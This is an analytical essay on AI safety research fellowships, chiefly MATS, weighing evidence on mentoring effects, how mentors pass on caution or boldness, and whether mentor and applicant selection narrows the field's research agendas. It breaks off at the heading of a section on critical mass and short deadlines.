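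A much shorter programme, CeMENT, has had a randomised trial. It is a two-day workshop that a committee of the American Economic Association runs for women who are assistant professors of economics. Small groups in the same field meet with senior economists, discuss each other's research, and get advice on publishing, grants and tenure. From 2004, the organisers assigned places at random among eligible applicants, so the women who got in should have been no more talented or ambitious, on average, than those who didn't.

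*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (2010), by Blau, Currie and colleagues, found that five years after the 2004 workshop, participants had about three more publications each than the control group and were 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a top journal. These early figures come from one small cohort. The same team's longer follow-up, *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (2020), found that participants were more likely to stay in academia and to have tenure at one of the world's top 30 or 50 institutions for economics.

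So even a short programme can affect a career. But the participants had already spent years learning to do research, and two days probably didn't change their judgement about which questions deserve work. They may have benefited more from learning how tenure committees think, submitting papers sooner, or having a group of peers to write to when a journal rejected them. A fellowship could help its fellows in the same ways and raise their chances of getting a job without doing much for their research taste.

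### What MATS fellows report

There is no comparable evidence on the effects of AI safety fellowships, but MATS asked fellows in its winter 2023–24 cohort to rate how much they had improved on a ten-point scale. On average, they reported a gain of 1.35 points in research taste. The gains were larger in breadth of knowledge (1.93) and depth of technical skill (1.53), and slightly smaller in working out how their research would reduce risk (1.25).

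The order is plausible, because a few months is enough to learn about many agendas but not to see how they turn out. The size of the gain is harder to interpret. A fellow can check whether they now understand a paper that baffled them in January, but they have no similar way to check their taste. As Krebs observed, people who have never worked near an outstanding scientist easily overrate themselves. A fellow who discovers how much better the mentor is at choosing problems might report little progress, or even a loss, despite having learned a great deal.

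Mentors of the same cohort thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could publish a first-author paper at a top conference within a year, and that 41% could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company. The mentors had chosen the fellows and worked with them, so their forecasts can't show what the programme added.

In 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni and analysed 106 of the 123 responses. The winter 2023–24 programme had 63 fellows. MATS attributed ten of the analysed responses to that programme and its extension, though a few more of its fellows may be counted under later cohorts they also joined. Seven of the ten reported a paper at a top conference, close to the mentors' forecast, and nine said they worked at an AI safety organisation.

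Only ten of the 63 fellows answered the survey, and nine of them worked in AI safety. The true share could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the other 53 did, to 98%, if all of them did. It is very likely nearer the top of that range, because people who apply to MATS usually want a career in AI safety, but we can't tell from the survey how near. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are more likely to respond.

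The figures on where alumni work have other problems. In the table for all cohorts, between 83% and 100% of respondents work at AI safety organisations, but MATS's written summary gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. The table also places all 18 respondents from one recent cohort at "frontier labs" and 94% of them at AI safety organisations, so the categories must overlap. "Frontier lab" usually means a company building the most advanced models, but the table may use the term more broadly. The survey supports the claim that most respondents work in AI safety, but not a much more precise one.

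MATS also asked alumni how the programme had helped them. They could apparently give more than one answer:

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

In MATS's own counts, alumni credited skill most often, slightly ahead of a stronger résumé and well ahead of connections. Yet MATS concluded that they named connections and résumés much more often than skills. That conclusion would make more sense if MATS had combined the answers about résumés, connections and references, which total 75. But one person may have given all three answers, so the total doesn't show that more people credited them than credited skill.

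The answers don't show whether alumni learned taste either, because the survey combines research skill with technical skill. Someone who learned to train probes and someone who learned when probes are worth training would have chosen the same answer. Alumni also can't observe everything that helped them. A former fellow knows they learned to code faster, but may never find out that a phone call from their mentor got them the job.

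### No comparison group

A survey of former fellows would not establish what they would have done without the fellowship, even if all of them answered truthfully. When the winter 2023–24 fellows arrived, MATS asked them how they would otherwise have spent the winter. About 24% expected to do alignment research on their own, 13% expected to do it with another mentor, and 21% would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. Some of the first two groups would surely have found jobs in AI safety anyway, perhaps a year later.

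Suppose 80% of a cohort's fellows end up working in AI safety. If 70% of the cohort would have done so without the programme, it changed the careers of one fellow in ten, but if only 30% would have, it changed the careers of half. A survey of alumni would look the same in both cases.

Comparing participants with rejected applicants would be much better than having no comparison group. The NIH study was possible because somebody had kept a box of index cards, and MATS has far richer records, including rejected applicants' scores and rankings. Unlike the NIH, MATS could also follow these applicants from the start. A trial that admitted some borderline candidates at random would be ideal.

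### From two years to twelve weeks

A 12-week fellowship is about an eighth as long as a two-year stay at the NIH. If the increase in papers were proportional to time, the 49% for two-year trainees would become about 6% for 12-week fellows. Counting the extension, most MATS fellows stay for roughly 40% to 60% of two years, but with less supervision in the later months.

Proportional scaling is only a rough guide. Newcomers may learn much of what they get from a programme in the first few weeks, such as what researchers do all day and whether they enjoy it. A doctor on a two-year programme could find out in the first month that he wanted to be a scientist. Other effects, such as the better judgement that comes from seeing several projects succeed or fail, may hardly begin within 12 weeks. Azoulay and colleagues ask how far such training can be diluted before its effects fade, but they can't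 answer the question with their data.

They suggest three features that may have made the programme work: it came early in people's research careers, brought many trainees together in one place, and encouraged independence. MATS resembles it most in bringing people together. It matches less well on timing, because 28% of the winter 2023–24 fellows already had a PhD or were working on one. Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate who worked at the NIH in the programme's early years, thought it important that trainees work on problems of their own choice instead of serving the senior investigator's research. Only some MATS streams let fellows choose their own problems.

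The effect of any programme also depends on what other training is available. The NIH programme's effect on publications was smaller for people who applied between 1973 and 1975, perhaps because good research training had become easier to find elsewhere. Many AI safety fellowships are now open, so an applicant whom MATS turns down may well train at another, and each programme probably makes less difference than it would if it were the only one.

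A 12-week fellowship can probably change whether someone works in AI safety. It may also have a lasting effect on how they choose research problems, but that is much less certain. A lasting effect is more plausible for fellows who stay for the extension or take a job near their mentor, because they keep getting the same kind of feedback.

A short programme can also turn away people who would have become good researchers. Lefkowitz struggled for a year before he had anything to publish. If he had needed a mentor's endorsement after 12 weeks to continue, he might well have gone back to treating patients.

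## How mentors pass on caution or risk-taking

A deadline might have sent Lefkowitz back to treating patients, and one could also lead fellows to avoid projects that probably won't work. Fellows could learn the same caution from their mentor.

### Risky or just unusual

A risky project has a low chance of success but a high value if it succeeds, while an unusual project is one that few other people would choose. A fellow who tests a deception probe on a model's answers in Icelandic may be the first to do so, but the project isn't risky because it will almost certainly produce something to report. A fellow who tries to prove that a trained network can never behave in some dangerous way has a much more familiar aim but will probably fail.

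Studies based on publication records tend to use keywords and citations to measure how unusual research is, not how likely it was to fail. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, measured risk and novelty separately for more than 100,000 NIH grants. The NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants less often than the safest tenth, by 4 to 11 percentage points depending on the measure of risk, but it renewed novel grants more often than others. The penalty for risk was larger for novice investigators. Some of the penalty may be for failure rather than risk, because one measure counted grants as risky if their papers were extreme successes or flops, and flops are a good reason not to renew a grant.

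### O'Connor's simulated labs

O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, used a simulation to test whether bold or cautious science would spread if successful labs trained more of the next generation. O'Connor adapted the simulation from a model of how poor research methods spread.

The simulation starts with 100 labs, each equally likely to be conservative or risky. In every round, each lab attempts a project. A conservative lab succeeds 80% of the time and earns 1 unit of credit when it does. Credit stands for whatever helps a lab's students get jobs, such as citations, prizes and fame. A risky lab earns a larger amount, u, when it succeeds, but its success rate p is lower and varies from lab to lab:

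p = max(0, cx² − f)

Here x is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn once for each risky lab. Squaring it makes low success rates common and high ones rare. The constant c determines how high the rates can go, and f ensures that some labs never succeed.

After each round, the simulation picks d labs at random and closes the oldest of them. It then picks another d labs at random, and a student from the one with the most accumulated credit founds a new lab. Students of conservative labs are also conservative and succeed 80% of the time. Students of risky labs always take risks, but they inherit their adviser's success rate only with probability t. Otherwise they get a new x.

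Suppose c = 0.4, f = 0.02 and u = 5. The best possible risky lab has x = 1 and a success rate of 0.38, so it earns 5 × 0.38 = 1.9 units a round on average, more than twice a conservative lab's 0.8. A lab with x = 0.5 succeeds 8% of the time and earns 0.4. Labs with x below about 0.22 earn nothing. The average success rate of a new risky lab with a fresh x is

∫₀¹ max(0, 0.4x² − 0.02) dx ≈ 0.116

which is worth about 0.58 units a round. A student of the best risky lab can therefore expect 1.9 units if they inherit its success rate and 0.58 if they don't, or 1.9t + 0.58(1 − t) overall. That beats a conservative student's 0.8 only if t is above about 0.17.

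### When boldness spreads

If students inherit their advisers' success rates, students from the best risky labs earn as much credit as their advisers did and train successful students themselves. Risky labs that keep failing produce no students, so the risky labs that remain succeed much more often than the original ones, and risk-taking spreads. If students don't inherit success rates, most risky labs in each new generation have poor odds of success. In simulations with c = 0.2, u = 7 and d = 10, conservative labs usually took over when t was low, and risky labs took over more often as t rose.

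But risky science can survive even when its average earnings are low. With t = 0, c = 0.2 and u = 10, risky labs started out earning about 0.5 units a round on average, well below 0.8, yet they took over as often as conservative labs did. Only labs with a lot of credit started new labs, so as long as a few risky labs were among the top earners, it hardly mattered how badly the rest did. Earnings in the worked example are spread in almost the same way, so risky science might well survive there even with t = 0.

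For the same reason, risky science did better in the simulations when competition was fiercer (a larger d). This goes against the suggestion that competition makes science conservative. O'Connor warns against relying on the result because real young scientists often have to publish quickly to get a job at all.

In this model, a student can pick up a mentor's appetite for risk without having the same success. A mentor whose bold project succeeded may have good research taste, which a student can partly learn, or may have been lucky. If it was luck, the student learns to take on long shots without learning how to choose them, and might have done better under a cautious mentor. Cautious work is also easier to pass on. For example, a student can repeat a mentor's probing experiment on a newer AI model and be fairly sure of getting a result.

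O'Connor assumes that students copy their adviser's attitude to risk, so the simulations can't show that they do. Nobody in the model changes strategy after a failure, and other labs learn nothing from a failed project. The model also leaves out people's choices of labs and projects. Cautious students may avoid risky labs. Lab heads may turn down risky projects to protect the students and postdocs who depend on them, so a mentor who is bold in their own work could still teach caution.

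### Whether boldness pays

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013; final version in the *American Sociological Review*, 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans estimated how well bold research is rewarded in biomedical chemistry. They built a network from nearly 6.5 million abstracts, linking two chemicals if the same article dealt with both. Only 14.2% of the links in articles published between 1983 and 2008 were new, and the rest repeated known ones.

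Articles with only known links between chemicals received 8.38 citations on average. Those with a new link between known chemicals received 11.00, and those that introduced a new chemical received 12.90. For a scientist who wants as many citations as possible, a new-link project is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 76% (8.38/11.00) of that of a repeat project, which uses only known links. For a new chemical, the threshold is 65% (8.38/12.90). So if repeat projects succeed 80% of the time, new links would have to succeed at least 61% of the time and new chemicals at least 52%.

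Foster and colleagues think the real success rates are lower than that, which would make repetition the better choice. That is plausible, but they couldn't check it because their data contain only projects that led to a publication. A new link may also be unusual without being risky. They found that prizewinners had introduced new chemicals and links more often than other scientists, but this finding leaves out everyone who did the same and won nothing.

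Scientists may therefore be cautious because caution is rewarded, whatever their mentors taught them. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) gives the example of a young researcher who has to publish often and so prefers incremental experiments. Daniele Fanelli, a Stanford researcher who was not involved in the study, told Inside Science that it had not established whether policy or rational choice caused the caution. It could be both, if policies make caution rational. Research Information's *Why do researchers often prefer safe over risky projects?* describes a model in which the need to reward effort inevitably discourages risk. Rewarding scientists only when a project produces results gives them more reason to work hard, but also a reason to choose projects that are likely to produce results.

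### Whether trainees take after their mentors

There is little direct evidence that mentors pass on an appetite for risk. Good evidence would require records of the projects trainees considered, including those they turned down, and how likely each seemed to fail. Researchers have instead studied whether trainees resemble their mentors in how unusual their work is or how much freedom they give their own students.

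The most relevant study, *Early career training and development of academic independence* (Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama, 2021), surveyed 188 life scientists who supervise students at Japanese universities about their own training and their current students. Those who had worked on unconventional topics during their doctorate were 67% more likely to have published original work in the last five years. Those who had major responsibility for choosing their doctoral subject were 27% more likely than those who had none to give a student the same responsibility. Scientists who had trained in labs with unorthodox methods also tended to run such labs. The results were similar when the analysis excluded scientists who had never left the lab where they trained.

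However, each respondent described both how they were trained and how they supervise, and people who value independence may remember having had more of it. The survey also covered only graduates with academic jobs, so it missed anyone whose unconventional thesis had ended their academic career. Of about 1,550 Japanese graduates whom the researchers looked up, only 587 had academic jobs by 2017.

Trainees also resemble their advisers in how widely they explore. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured this for 87,840 scientists. The number of fields a scientist has published in grows roughly in proportion to N^β, where N is their number of papers, so a higher β means wider exploration. For Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, β was 0.72, so ten times as many papers covered about five times as many fields. For the physicist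 Giovanni Abbiendi, β was 0.23, so ten times as many papers covered only 1.7 times as many fields. Scientists tended to have a β similar to their adviser's. Part of the resemblance could come from their discipline, since an adviser and student usually share one and some disciplines offer more chances to explore.

*Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* offers similar evidence. Students of late-career advisers wrote slightly more disruptive papers, meaning papers that later researchers tend to cite without also citing the earlier work behind them. The difference was no longer significant after the study adjusted for how disruptive the advisers' own papers were. We would expect this if students take after their advisers or choose advisers who are like them.

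Mentors and students probably resemble each other partly because they choose to work with people like themselves. In *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023), professors' willingness to take risks in their personal lives was one of the best predictors of how risky they considered their research. A thesis adviser probably has little influence on how someone behaves outside work, so some people must already be bold before they meet their adviser. The survey's designers also note that some professors may exaggerate their risk-taking in both answers.

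Mentors can also make trainees cautious without being cautious themselves. *Sustainable development of science and scientists* (Shibayama, 2019) studied 162 professors and their 791 doctoral students in Japanese life science labs. Students with more autonomy performed worse in the short term but better in the long term. The weaker short-term performance hurts the professor, who generally gains nothing from the later success, so even a bold professor has a reason to keep control of the important decisions.

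Trainees may need practice at those decisions in particular. Institute for Future Initiatives' *A research paper from Prof. Sotaro Shibayama's group* summarises a later study by Pauline Mattsson and Shibayama. Life scientists who had spent more of their training finding and framing questions later produced more novel research, while those who had spent more of it producing results later produced fewer novel findings. Both effects lasted over ten years after people changed topics. The study has 270 respondents, as did the earlier Japanese survey, so the two probably use the same data and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

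Mentors probably pass on some habits of exploring and of giving trainees freedom, but it is much less certain whether they also pass on a willingness to accept a high chance of failure.

### Time and job security

In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop the riskiest of the three projects in a grant application. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and it eventually earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. If he hadn't had strong data when the grant came up for renewal, he would have lost his funding.

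*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tells this story and then tests whether more forgiving funding leads to bolder work. It compares 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still had to apply for ordinary grants. HHMI typically appoints people for five years, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review.

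After adjusting for the scientists' earlier records, the researchers estimated that an HHMI appointment increased total papers by 39% and papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment. The researchers take the flops as a sign of riskier choices, but flops rose by about as much as total papers did, so a typical HHMI paper was probably no more likely to flop than before. The HHMI scientists also changed their research topics more than the comparison group did, which is better evidence of exploration.

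The effect on top papers may be too good to be true, according to the blog Nintil. Before their appointment, the HHMI scientists already had more than twice as many papers in the top 1% as the comparison group, a difference that is hard to adjust for fully. The two groups published at similar rates for three years after the appointments, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five.

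HHMI scientists also trained more future winners of early-career prizes, an average of 1.13 each compared with 0.23. They may have taught their trainees to take good risks, or, as Azoulay and colleagues point out, talented young people who like to explore may have sought out their labs.

More time may not make people bolder if their jobs are insecure. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered American professors hypothetical grants of random size and length and asked how they would change their research. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take on risky projects. Realistic changes in a grant's terms altered the probability of choosing a strategy by only one or two percentage points.

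Tenure seems to change what academics work on. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American academics for the five years before and the five years after they got tenure. Their output rose steeply and typically peaked the year before tenure. Afterwards their research became more novel, and about two-thirds took up at least one new topic, but fewer of their papers were highly cited. Output followed the same pattern whether people got tenure 6 or 14 years after their doctorate, so it depends on the job and not just on age. These academics had the same past mentors before and after tenure, so some of the caution that young researchers seem to have learned from a mentor is probably a response to their next evaluation.

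### Twelve weeks, a paper and a reference

A MATS fellow has less time and security than an academic before tenure, and soon needs their mentor's endorsement to continue. A reference can matter as much as a paper. MATS requires two references from applicants, according to *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025). A fellow's mentor is an obvious person to ask for the next reference.

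Some fellows also get little practice at choosing a question. A mentor listed in MATS's *Founding and field building* sets aside one to two weeks for working out what to do and the rest of the fellowship for doing it, which is sensible when time is short.

Suppose a fellow can choose between two projects. A safe one has an 80% chance of a publishable result within 12 weeks, worth 1 unit to the field. A risky one has a 10% chance of a result worth 20 units. On average, the risky project is worth 2 units and the safe one 0.8. But if the fellow's next position depends on having a result, the safe project gives them an 80% chance of getting the position and the risky one 10%. A mentor who recommends the safe project may be giving good career advice, but the fellow could easily take it as a judgement that the safe project is better research.

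The pressure depends partly on the mentor. According to *Apply to MATS 8.0*, mentors differ considerably in how much they emphasise outputs over process. A mentor who cares about process can give a good reference to someone whose well-designed experiment found nothing. Fellows may also overestimate the danger. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors gave an average rating of 8.1 out of 10 when asked how strongly they believed a fellow should receive support to continue. There seems to be no published comparison of the projects fellows choose under shorter and longer deadlines, so the argument that 12 weeks makes them cautious relies on studies of people much further into their careers.

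### Failing cheaply

A fellowship could also be a good time to take a risk. A fellow whose project fails loses 12 weeks and still receives the stipend, whereas a doctoral student can lose years. But a fellow usually has only one project to show at the end, while a professor who runs ten risky projects can have seven fail and still have three papers.

Some researchers think beginners need an early success more than practice at taking risks. In the comments on *Picking mentors for research programmes*, a post by a former MATS participant, one person argued that new researchers overvalue ambitious projects and undervalue easy ones, such as replicating a paper and then varying the model's architecture. Another replied that new graduate students at top computer science departments tend to make the opposite mistake, perhaps because they needed a paper to get in. The second commenter agreed, though,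 that many early MATS fellows had been too ambitious.

Beginners' failures are also less informative. Suppose an idea has a 20% chance of being right. If it is right, an expert would get it to work 90% of the time and a beginner 40%. If it is wrong, nobody would. The chance that the idea is right drops to about 2% after an expert fails, but only to about 13% after a beginner fails. The beginner has spent the summer on the idea without learning much about whether it is right, unless the mentor can tell whether the idea or the execution was at fault.

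A fellow can get some of the benefits of both approaches by testing the riskiest part of a project first. Suppose the fellow can find out in two weeks whether the risky idea in the earlier example has a fatal flaw, and three in four such ideas do. The rest succeed 40% of the time, which keeps the overall chance of success at 10%. If the idea fails the test, the fellow switches to the safe project and has a 70% chance of finishing it in the remaining ten weeks. The fellow now has a 62.5% chance of ending with a result, and the expected value to the field is about 2.5 units, which is higher than for either project alone.

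*Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) found that scientists who combined risk-taking with continuity later had more impact, though it doesn't establish that the combination was the cause.

Early tests only help with ideas that can fail quickly. A fellow attempting a proof may not know after 12 weeks whether the approach is hopeless or needs another month. Such work may fit better in an agenda incubator, a programme that helps people develop their own agendas. Within a fellowship, it requires a mentor willing to endorse someone with no finished work to show.

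## When many researchers share the same few agendas

One fellow who picks the project their mentor favours makes little difference to a field, but if most of the 2,000 or more fellows a year do the same, the field's research will follow the agendas of whoever happens to be mentoring. This can lead to agenda homogenization, a fall in the variety of agendas a field pursues, regardless of how good the remaining ones are.

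Homogenization can be good. Chemistry improved when experiments led chemists to abandon phlogiston, a substance they had thought burning materials released. AI safety researchers seldom get such clear results, so they may instead come to agree because they share a mentor, a funder or a job market.

Suppose eight of ten established researchers favour AI control. If they trained in different places and tried other approaches first, a newcomer has a good reason to follow them. If six of the eight took the view from the same mentor, their agreement is closer to three independent opinions than to eight. Counting how many researchers work on each agenda would give the same result in both cases, so it can show that a field has narrowed but not whether the narrowing was justified.

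### How MATS staffs its agendas

MATS calls its selection process a "chain of trust". Advisers choose the mentors, mentors choose the fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. MATS staff oversee each step but rely on the experts to judge the research.

For the winter 2024–25 MATS cohort, 87 researchers applied to be mentors. They asked for a total of 223 fellows, while MATS expected to take 80. MATS invited about 30 people to advise it, and the 12 who were available rated the prospective mentors from 1 to 10, mostly within their own areas. The median applicant had ratings from four advisers.

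As a rule, MATS accepted everyone with an average rating of 7 or more. It filled the remaining places from those rated between 5 and 7, choosing some to add variety, partly because staff suspected that the advisers shared biases. For neglected areas, it paid special attention to specialists' ratings.

Averaging the ratings favours agendas that nobody objects to. An applicant whom four advisers each rate 7 gets in. One who gets two 10s and two 2s averages 6 and has to compete for a leftover place, although two experts think the work is outstanding. An applicant who averages 4 is normally rejected, however different their agenda is from the others. MATS also considered the advisers' confidence and, in close cases, their written notes, so a strong advocate could still affect the decision.

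| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted as mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 10 |

(The breakdown of applicants adds up to 86, one short of the total. "AI agency" covers theoretical work on how agents behave and cooperate.)

MATS accepted 61% of the applicants in oversight and control but only 29% of those in interpretability. A likely reason is that MATS had decided to cut back on interpretability. The advisers' fields don't explain the difference, because six of the 12 worked on interpretability and six on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

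A year earlier, 44% of fellows had worked on interpretability, and 52% of the talks at the final symposium were about it. Nanda alone supervised 10 of the 63 fellows. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, MATS said it wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets" and that mechanistic interpretability had taken up too much of it. MATS also worried about accidentally steering the whole field, since it had about 60 fellows and estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers.

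By winter 2024–25, the share of fellows in interpretability had fallen to 23%, even though more people had applied to mentor in it than in any other track. So a programme can change its mix of agendas within a year by choosing different mentors, but whether the new mix is better depends on the judgement of the people who choose them.

### Which applicants get through

MATS (2026) analysed the first central review of applicants, which was for the Summer 2026 cohort. Some features of the review favoured people who already resembled the field's researchers.

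In the empirical track, MATS multiplied each applicant's research-skills score by 1 if their experience directly matched the streams they had chosen, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant, according to its *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*. Research skills make up half of the composite score, so an 8 out of 10 for research adds 4 points for an applicant with directly matching experience and 2.4 for one with distant experience. The second applicant would need to score 4.6 points higher on technical execution to catch up. This discount makes sense if fellows have to be productive within 12 weeks, but people from distant fields are also the most likely to bring an unfamiliar agenda.

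References had a similar effect. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 7.2% of everyone else, a larger gap than for any other type of reference. Much of this gap probably reflects experience, because people with such a referee have usually worked in the field already. Among empirical applicants who reached the mentors, having such a referee predicted ranking only slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.57), and the composite score predicted it better. MATS's analyst nevertheless suggested showing these references to mentors more prominently, which would help people who already have contacts in the field.

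MATS also asked applicants to put AI risks in order and scored how closely their order matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 3.8% of the applicants in the bottom fifth on this score and 15.1% of those in the top fifth. Most of the difference arose before mentors saw the applications. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* finds that adding the score to the composite in the final stage raised the AUC from 0.678 to 0.705, an improvement that could be due to chance.

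The question is meant to find people who want to work on AI safety for the right reasons. But an applicant who has thought about the risks for years and disagrees with the reference ordering gets the same low score as one who has never thought about them. People who rank risks similarly will probably favour similar agendas, so selecting for agreement about risks can narrow the research even if no mentor intends it.

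Differences between streams work against this narrowing. In MATS's regressions, mathematical ability was the strongest predictor of whom interpretability streams ranked, with a standardised coefficient of 1.16. For control and oversight streams, the coefficient for mathematical ability was 0.15, and software engineering (0.49) and soft skills (0.46) were stronger predictors. For streams that test models for dangerous capabilities, the coefficient for mathematical ability was slightly negative. These estimates are rough because each group of streams ranked only 41 to 60 people, but they suggest that streams with different agendas recruit different kinds of researcher.

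The central filter may remove some of those people before they reach the interpretability streams, where mathematics counts most. Mathematics makes up only 7% of the composite (a fifth of the 35% for technical execution), so a strong mathematician who codes poorly could miss the cut-off.

### Project lists at AI companies

Fellowships at AI companies help staff the companies' own agendas. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. OpenAI's list of priority areas for its fellowship includes safety evaluation, robustness, oversight of AI agents, privacy-preserving methods and severe misuse.

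Both companies also have streams at MATS. Of the 11 mentors on MATS's *Anthropic* page, ten list "misalignment science" as one of their areas and nine list "AI control and monitoring". Of the 18 on the *OpenAI Safety Team* page, 12 list methods for training models to be aligned and nine list control and monitoring. Both streams cover oversight, control, interpretability, robustness to attack and security, but only Anthropic's lists AI welfare and only OpenAI's lists concentration of power.

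Anthropic's stream matches fellows to projects much as the megastream did, so a fellow's own idea presumably needs a mentor who will adopt it. OpenAI's mentors give most fellows work that fits into the mentors' ongoing research. They care more about whether an applicant shares interests with one or two mentors than about broad interest in the field.

The two lists may be similar because the companies have similar problems. Both sell AI agents that write and run code, and both need to stop those agents from doing damage. But the mentors have also learned from each other. Tomek Korbak, who mentors for OpenAI, previously worked at Anthropic, and before that at New York University with Ethan Perez and Sam Bowman, who now mentor for Anthropic. Stephen McAleer moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. The lists alone can't show how much of the overlap each explanation accounts for.

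Companies also influence what is missing from the lists. A former OpenAI employee told the news site Transformer that staff avoid projects they don't expect to get permission to publish. This is one anonymous account, but the incentive it describes is plausible. If several companies are reluctant to publish the same kinds of results, their fellowships will tend to leave the same gaps.

### Counting agendas

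A simple count of agendas can mislead, because a field with five agendas and 96% of its researchers on one of them is hardly more varied than a field with one. Economists and ecologists use a measure that takes the shares into account:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²)

Here s₁ is the share of people in the first category, s₂ the share in the second, and so on. If five tracks each have a fifth of the fellows, the squares add up to 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, and the effective number is 5. If all the fellows are in one track, the effective number is 1. In the 96% example, with 1% in each of the other tracks, it is 1.08.

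In winter 2024–25, MATS's five tracks had 24, 18, 17, 10 and 8 fellows. The squared shares add up to 0.228, so the effective number of tracks is about 4.4 out of a possible 5. It was 4.8 among that cohort's mentor applicants and 4.7 among the mentors MATS accepted, so variety fell slightly at each step. For the previous winter's interpretability-heavy cohort, MATS's reported shares give about 3.7 or 3.8, although the categories were slightly different.

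Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, gave more recent shares in January 2026 on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. (The podcast's host has donated to MATS, and MATS sponsors the podcast.) The programme then running was about 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control, 12% agency, 10% governance and 9% security. These add up to 102% because of rounding. After correcting for that, the effective number is 5.1 out of 6. The increase from 4.4 comes entirely from the new security category, without which the figure would still be 4.4 out of 5.

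These numbers depend heavily on how MATS divides research into tracks. It has since put most work on evaluations, interpretability, and oversight and control into a single empirical track. Merging those three categories in Kidd's figures lowers the effective number from 5.1 to 1.9, even though the research itself is the same. The higher figure measures variety in what researchers study, while the lower one is closer to measuring variety in how they study it, because most of the merged group run experiments on today's language models.

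Because the tracks are broad, the effective number also doesn't reflect how similar the projects within a track are. If all 24 fellows in oversight and control had spent the winter testing whether one model can catch another sabotaging code, it would still have been 4.4. Similar projects can also be counted under different tracks. Training a probe to detect deception could count as interpretability, control or evaluations, so three fellows with nearly identical projects might appear to add to the variety.

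A finer count would classify individual projects by their question, method and main assumptions. For summer 2026, MATS grouped the 34 streams open to empirical applicants, leaving out Nanda's, which selects its fellows separately. It counted 13 in control and oversight, 11 in tests for dangerous capabilities and 8 in interpretability, with one stream in two groups. These groups are more informative than a single empirical track, but the 13 control streams could still be following 13 different agendas or only two. The count also covers only one programme, and the wider field may have a different mix.

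### The case for spreading bets

How much variety should a field have? The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave an influential answer in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Kitcher imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and can choose between two methods, one more promising than the other. Applied to research agendas, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows which agenda will succeed, and more than one has a real chance.
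2. Beyond some point, each extra researcher adds less to an agenda than the one before.
3. Everyone benefits if any agenda succeeds, whoever worked on it.
4. Researchers who each choose the agenda most likely to succeed will all choose the same one.
5. So the field does better if some researchers work on an agenda that looks less promising.

For example, suppose a field has 100 researchers and two agendas, at most one of which can work. Agenda A has a 60% chance of being the right approach, and agenda B has a 30% chance. If an agenda is right, n researchers will make it succeed with probability 1 − e^(−n/30), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. With n people on A and the rest on B, the field's chance of success is

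0.6(1 − e^(−n/30)) + 0.3(1 − e^(−(100 − n)/30))

If everyone works on A, the chance is 58%. The best division puts about 60 people on A and 40 on B, which raises the chance by 16 percentage points, to 74%. The 40 people on B can see that their agenda is half as likely to be right as A. Choosing B would be a mistake for someone who was the only researcher in the world, but the group does better when some of its members choose it.

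Kitcher's more surprising claim was that ambition can produce a good division without anyone planning it. Suppose researchers want the credit for solving the problem, and everyone working on the agenda that succeeds is equally likely to get it. When all 100 work on A, each has a 0.6% chance of getting the credit. The first person to switch to B would have no competitors there, and so a chance of about 1%. People keep switching until their chances are the same on either agenda, which happens with about 78 people on A and 22 on B. The field's chance of success is then 71%, nearly as high as with the best division.

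In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens asked why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argued that this rule divides researchers efficiently among projects when a second success adds little, as when a molecule's structure is already known.

These incentives are weaker in AI safety. A fellow who moves to a neglected agenda gives up a share of the credit and may also lose the mentor's endorsement and job prospects they could expect on a popular one. Success is also hard to recognise, so a lone researcher on agenda B may be right and never get the credit. A second success can be very valuable too, because a working safeguard is useful as a backup to another. If ambition doesn't spread researchers across agendas, somebody has to do it deliberately, and at MATS that job falls to the people who choose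 the mentors.

### Better agendas, critical mass and short deadlines

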